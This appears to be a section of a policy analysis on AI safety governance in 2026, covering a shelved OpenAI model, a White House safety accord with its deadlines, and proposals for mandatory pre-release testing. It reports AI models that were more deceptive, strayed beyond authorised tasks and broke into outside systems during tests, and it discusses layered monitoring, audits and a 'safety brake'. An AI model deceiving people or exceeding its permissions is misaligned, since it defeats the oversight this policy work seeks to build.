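Two inspectors with the same minutes and staff records would usually give the same answers to these questions. They would have more trouble agreeing on Measure 8.2, which requires "appropriate" staff, money, information and computing power. Comparing what the safety team requested with what it received would partly solve this. If the team asked for 1,000 hours of computing time and got 50, the company should have to explain why. Measure 8.3, which calls for a healthy risk culture, is even harder to assess. Staff surveys can measure whether people feel able to raise concerns, but a company could learn to coach its staff on their answers.

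Such a checklist takes little effort to apply to every large developer. It would show whether someone had the job of stopping a dangerous model, but not whether that person recognised one.

### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

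OpenAI's cancellation of a release is good evidence that an internal criterion can affect a decision. A company that cancels a release loses sales and gives its competitors time, so OpenAI had little reason to do it for show. Publishing a framework is weaker evidence because a company gives up almost nothing by doing it.

Outsiders could verify that the model didn't come out when planned, but not which tests it failed, by how much, or whether OpenAI had set the standard before it saw the results. They also couldn't check whether any earlier model would have failed too. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It may have behaved better, or OpenAI may have judged it differently, and it is hard to tell which without the same test results for both models.

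SB 53 doesn't close this gap. Developers must publish test results only when they make a model available to others, so a company that holds a model back doesn't have to publish anything about it. If OpenAI kept using the model internally, it would have to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. A rule could require developers who cite safety as the reason for a decision to publish the test and the threshold, though perhaps not the dangerous details.

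The case also doesn't show that OpenAI applies its criteria consistently. The day after the decision became public, The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Because OpenAI makes both kinds of decision in private, it can choose which to announce.

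### The White House accord and its deadlines

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which includes xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of them.

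The accord also asks companies to make sure their models don't break into computer systems. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents. SB 53 defines reportable incidents so narrowly that companies would often not have to report a break-in that injured nobody. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

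The original text had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to the dates below on 3 December.

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit has to finish |
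| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | How much the controls have to achieve |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | What the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | Whether the meeting takes place |

The accord's dates make it easier to check than the Dumfries House Principles. On 1 January, journalists can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But a company can meet the deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor then spends a week on one product. The companies also write their own minimum standards, and the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, doesn't mention any duty to publish them.

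Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's biggest gap is its failure to define independence. A firm that helped design a company's controls could later be paid to judge them, and customers could mistake a clean report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole model. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties and reports that explain what they left out. Her company, Schellman, sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but her criticism is right. Financial auditors have had independence rules for decades because the companies they examine pay them.

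The accord could gain some legal force through California law. If one of the six companies includes the outside audit in the framework it publishes under SB 53 and then skips the audit, the state's Attorney General can sue. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to leave the audit out of its framework.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord and called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu describes the accord as formal self-regulation, which fits because its signatories choose both the standards and the people who check them.

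### Proposals for mandatory testing

Two months later, some of the companies' leaders were asking for more than self-regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

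Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that governments test "frontier-defining" models before release and give less advanced models less scrutiny. Governments would also limit AI that carries out AI research by itself, tightening the limits as the AI became more capable and worked with less human direction. The law would authorize governments in advance to demand more information, add safeguards or restrict access to computing power if other abilities proved too dangerous. Microsoft also wants an outside "safety brake" that could stop high-risk systems if they exceeded their permissions.

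Support for testing extends beyond companies. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, jointly led the safety discussions at a United Nations meeting on AI in July 2026. In their joint article, they call for independent tests against agreed thresholds before release.

A law can require tests without requiring a model to pass them. Microsoft wants governments to set standards for safety and robustness, and wants test results to influence what may go ahead, but legislators would still have to decide which results block a release. Legislators couldn't take those thresholds from existing benchmarks, given what Yu and colleagues found. As with the EU's high-risk systems, they could start by requiring comparable tests and add limits later. Until then, expert officials could judge the results and publish their reasons.

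The approach could work at scale if it covered few models. Suppose six companies each release five major models a year and each test takes 60 days. Testers would have about five models to examine at any time, which a well-funded institute could manage. If the duty also covered weekly updates, they would have about 50 at a time, and companies would have to wait for permission to fix mistakes. Legislators would therefore have to define which updates count as a new model. SB 53 largely leaves this to the developer, which must explain in its framework how it decides that a change is substantial.

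Countries could also share some testing. Microsoft proposes that governments agree on methods, evidence and evaluators' qualifications, so that one government could accept another's assessment. UN vehicle approvals already work in a similar way and carry the same risk that companies will choose the most lenient authority.

### Who benefits from these rules

The companies proposing rules have a lot of money at stake. In the prospectus for its public share sale, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, Basu reports, and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A safety law could reassure customers and investors, and would slow Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic. Microsoft sells computing power and AI services, and wants governments to build on practices that the industry already uses. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory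 capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

One objection is that testing and reporting would cost smaller developers a larger share of their revenue. If the work cost $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 1% of it, and one with revenue of $50 billion only 0.01%. Delays could hurt even more, since a start-up with enough cash for a year would use up about a sixth of it during a 60-day test. Desai also warns that expensive audits could shut smaller firms out.

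SB 53 addresses much of this by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. It also doesn't cover a small firm that adapts someone else's frontier model, because the firm itself hasn't used enough computing power to reach the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company that can afford a training run of that size can probably afford to test the result. But California's legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous if it is stolen or misused.

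The more serious objection is that large developers could shape the tests to favor themselves. A large developer could support a threshold that its own safeguards happen to meet, or a test that only its own tools can run, and a government with few experts might not notice. A competitor with a different but equally safe design would then fail. This is another reason for public authorities to set the thresholds, and to take evidence from smaller developers and independent researchers. It's a weak reason to leave testing voluntary, because the same large companies already choose the tests and thresholds, and can change both.
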